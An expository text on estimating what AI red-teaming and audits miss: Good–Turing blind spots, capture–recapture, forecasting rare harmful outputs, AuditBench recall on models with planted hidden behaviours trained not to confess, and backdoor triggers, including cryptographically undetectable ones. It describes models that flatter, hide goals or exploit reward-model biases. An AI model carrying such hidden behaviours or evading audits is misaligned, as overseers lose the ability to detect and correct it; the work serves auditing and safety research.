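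The paper presents its measure as a Good–Turing method, but its results use observed frequencies as probabilities. This gives every unseen kind a probability of zero, so with τ = 1 the blind-spot mass would always be zero. The published figures therefore cover only kinds that appear in the data but are rare.

A blind spot is also not the same as a failure, since a model may handle unfamiliar inputs well. Pal and colleagues write overall accuracy as

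(1 − B) × accuracy on well-covered inputs + B × accuracy on the rest.

If B, the share of poorly covered inputs, is 30% and the model is right on 95% of well-covered inputs, its overall accuracy could be from 66.5% to 96.5%. To narrow this range, the developer has to test the poorly covered inputs. Fixing the division of inputs before looking at the data also helps, as does reporting the estimate for a coarser and a finer division.

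### Why adaptive searches break these estimates

All these formulas assume that each test is an independent draw from the same population. Red teams deliberately violate this assumption by using each response to choose the next input.

The resulting estimate can be too low or too high. Suppose an attacker model sends 1,000 versions of one trick and 400 of them succeed. All 400 are the same type of failure, so no type has occurred exactly once, and the estimated chance of finding a new type is zero even if many other tricks would work. A search that discards any success resembling an earlier one makes the estimate too high, because nearly every type it records occurs once.

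*Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) proposes corrected estimators for fuzzers that learn from earlier inputs during a search. The chance that such a fuzzer finds a particular error rises over time, so estimators designed for random tests put the remaining risk far too low. An engineer who relied on them might stop when the search needed to run orders of magnitude longer. A language model that rewrites prompts adapts less regularly than these fuzzers, so a red team would have to check any such correction on its own search.

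Even an accurate estimate applies only to attackers who are no better equipped than the tester. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) states that, in security assessments, the attacker must have similar or fewer resources and a similar or less efficient tool.

A practical solution is to use an adaptive search to find failures and a separate random sample to estimate how common they are. Two adaptive searches that don't share results can also give a rough estimate of how many types of failure both missed. Suppose one red team finds 20 types, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The first team found two-thirds of the second team's types. If it also found two-thirds of all types, there are 30 in total, and five are missing from the combined list of 25.

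Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. The estimate will be too low if some failures are easy for everyone to find, because the two lists then overlap more than they would by chance. Two red teams that use the same language model to write their attacks are likely to have this problem.

### Forecasting rare behaviours from near misses

A test that ends safely may still have come close to a failure. If a chatbot refuses a harmful request, there may be a small chance that it would comply on another run. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the query's elicitation probability. They use the highest values in a small test to forecast the highest values among far more queries:

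1. Draw a sample of queries, such as 1,000, and measure the elicitation probability p of each one.
2. Convert each p to the score −ln(−ln p), which increases with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores. Plot each one against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line.
4. Extend the line to find the score that only one query in 100,000 would reach, and convert it back to a probability.

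The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large or small values. The highest values of many distributions follow such a line. The line implies that −ln p shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in the number of queries. In the example below, the factor is two-thirds. For simplicity, the example starts from two measured values instead of ten.

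| Number of queries | −ln p for the riskiest query | Probability p | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% | measured |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% | measured |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 6.5% | forecast |

A developer who ran each of the 1,000 queries once would probably see no failure. If the forecast is right, the riskiest of a million queries would fail about once in 15 attempts.

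Many small risks can also add up, even if no single query is dangerous. If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of getting at least one is 63%.

Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used up to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested this on two Claude models from 2024 and the base versions of both. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000.

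The forecasts had an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to compute if the tester can see the model's word probabilities. In a more realistic test, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each query and counted those that contained a key piece of information. The forecasts were right in three cases out of four about whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

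The method assumes that future queries come from the same population as the test queries. This assumption would fail if attackers adjusted their prompts to the model's responses, or if people started using the model for a new purpose. A new version of the model also needs a new forecast. Jones and colleagues suggest taking queries from past use or a beta test, and updating the forecast while the model is in use.

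The riskiest test queries must also resemble the even riskier ones that come later. A model might behave perfectly on every ordinary query but fail whenever it receives a secret password. The ten highest scores would then show no sign of the problem.

When a behaviour is rare even on one known query, estimating its probability by repeated sampling takes a lot of compute. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) estimates such probabilities by training the model's weights, and the training requires no examples of the behaviour.

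### Recall on planted behaviours

Researchers can also estimate what a search misses by planting behaviours in a model and measuring recall, the share of the planted patterns that the search finds.

The 56 AuditBench models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in many conversations. Others depend on the input. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic, and another favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues planted every behaviour in four ways and trained the models not to confess.

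The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, working as an agent. It could chat with a model and, in most conditions, use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right.

| Tools available to the investigator | Successful investigations |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and summaries of Petri audits | 30.9% |
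| Chat and prefilling: the model continues an answer that someone else began | 51.6% |
| Chat and user sampling: the model writes the user's message | 53.2% |
| Chat and text completion: the model continues raw text, outside any chat | 58.0% |

The last three tools used a second language model to write many varied prompts. Without the second model, the investigator did no better than with chat alone, partly because it often didn't use the tool it was given. In two-thirds of the runs where text completion was available, the investigator never tried it.

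The Petri summaries came from audits with 106 of the tool's standard seed instructions, which mostly concern dramatic situations such as an opportunity for sabotage. The summaries improved results for some behaviours and worsened them for others. With them, the investigator identified the models that defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone. But it identified the models that care strongly about animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 for chat alone. Investigators given the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those without them, and many used those questions to follow up ideas from Petri. A tester could avoid this by running the two investigations separately and merging the results.

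Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. They taught half of the models their behaviour through documents that described it, and the other half through example conversations. To discourage confessions, they trained some models only on answers that revealed nothing, and others also on confessions marked as bad examples.

Averaged over all the tools, investigators succeeded on 51.3% of runs with the easiest training combination (documents and good examples only) and 22.2% with the hardest (conversations and both kinds of example). Text completion reached more than 82% on models trained on documents, but on the hardest group no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. A recall figure measured on models trained one way can therefore be very misleading for models trained another way.

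Newer tools have raised some of these figures. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports success rates of about 83% to 91% for a tool that pushes the model's activations towards honesty. The models tested were trained on documents, and text completion already did nearly as well on them.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used hundreds of models with known planted behaviours to train a small set of extra weights that makes such a model describe its own behaviour. An investigator using this tool succeeded in 59% of runs on AuditBench, versus 53% with the next-best tool they compared.

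False alarms do not affect these figures. An investigator that makes ten guesses, only one of them right, scores as well as an investigator that makes only the right guess. A tester who doesn't know the answer would have to check all ten.

The denominator of recall can also be wrong, because a model may barely show the behaviour planted in it. Failing to find such a behaviour is little evidence about the quality of the search. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models against Qwen3-14B, an ordinary model. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and at least 20 percentage points more often than Qwen3-14B did. Only seven passed. Sheshadri and colleagues did verify that each of their Llama models showed its behaviour more often than the untrained version.

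### Whether planted behaviours resemble natural ones

High recall on planted behaviours is useful only if natural behaviours are about as easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their planted behaviours may be easier to find. They trained each one in explicitly, and narrow training tends to change a small, recognisable part of a model's activations. Behaviours that emerge from ordinary training may be spread more widely across the activations.

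Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the method of planting a quirk matters. They gave each small model one of three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever the conversation turned to military topics. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that nearly all the models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Four tools that read or alter activations gave very different results depending on the training method.

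The most realistic method, mixing the quirk into the model's original training data, often produced quirks that were harder to find. Quirks that a model acquired by imitating another model's answers were usually even harder to find. The models had only about a billion parameters, and the experiment did not compare black-box tools. Still, the results are a good reason to treat published recall figures for activation-reading tools as optimistic.

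Planting a behaviour can also make it harder to find, by damaging the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined released models with a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. These models had learned in training to answer only "yes" or "no", and some could no longer explain their decisions. In a second collection of 19 models, a tool that translates activations into likely words worked better on models that had kept more general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Wang and colleagues recommend checking that planting a behaviour has not damaged the model's knowledge, conversation or reasoning.

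Shenoy and colleagues compared behaviours planted before they trained their extra weights with behaviours planted afterwards. The models described two behaviours planted afterwards in 22% and 26% of answers. When the behaviour was already in the original model, the rates were 10% or lower. Natural behaviours are often already in the original model too, since the developer has no earlier version of the model without them.

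Real models may also have many related behaviours instead of one. Shenoy and colleagues tried their tool on a model trained to exploit 52 biases in a reward model. The tool revealed 16 of the biases, but never the aim that connected them, which was to get a high reward. Tests that plant single quirks would not measure how well a tool finds such an aim.

It therefore makes sense to plant several kinds of behaviour in several ways and report recall for each kind. To learn whether they would notice a penalty for mentioning a guarantor, the loan auditors can plant one penalty of 2 percentage points and another of 10. If they find only the larger one, they will have a rough idea of the smallest effect their search can detect.

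### Triggers that no test is likely to find

The hardest patterns to find are hidden triggers, inputs that someone has deliberately linked to a different behaviour. Suppose the loan model approves any letter that contains a secret phrase of four words, each from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are

10,000^4 = 10^16

possible phrases. A tester who tried a million per second would need 10^10 seconds, or 317 years, to go through them all. A billion random phrases would have a one-in-ten-million chance of including the right one. A covering array doesn't help either, because covering every combination of four words means testing all 10^16.

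Sampling real letters would correctly show that the trigger hardly ever affects ordinary applicants. But the person who planted it can use it whenever they like, so its frequency in past letters is a poor measure of the danger.

Cryptographers have proved that some triggers can't be found with any practical number of queries. The model checks whether its input contains a valid digital signature and changes its output only if it does. Without the secret key, a tester would have to forge a signature to see the change, which the proof assumes is infeasible. For certain simple types of network, there are also proofs that even someone who can read all the weights can't efficiently tell a model with a trigger from one without. These results concern deliberately constructed models. They do not imply that ordinary training produces such triggers or that every planted trigger is this well hidden.

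Many triggers are easier to find because part of the phrase has part of the effect. If each correct word slightly raises the probability of approval, a tester who can see that probability can find the words one at a time. For a phrase of four words, each from a list of 10,000, this takes at most 4 × 10,000 = 40,000 tests instead of 10^16. The signature method prevents such a search because an almost valid signature has no effect.

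Access to the training data can help even more. If the model learned the trigger phrase from examples, the phrase must appear in them. A collection of a billion words contains at most a billion different four-word sequences, which a tester could try in under 17 minutes at the same speed. This method fails if the trigger words were not next to each other in the data, or if someone changed the model's weights directly.

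A model may also reveal a trigger when it imitates its training data. With user sampling, the AuditBench model that praises Anthropic researchers wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator used this clue to identify the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two versions of the model, but rarely identified it with chat alone.

Tools with access to the weights can sometimes detect the effect of a trigger without finding the trigger. Shenoy and colleagues trained nine models to answer harmful requests written in a cipher but to behave normally otherwise. Their tool reported that the model would help with harmful requests at least once for seven of the nine models, and in 57.8% of runs overall. Its output never mentioned the ciphers, so a tester would not learn which inputs triggered the behavior.
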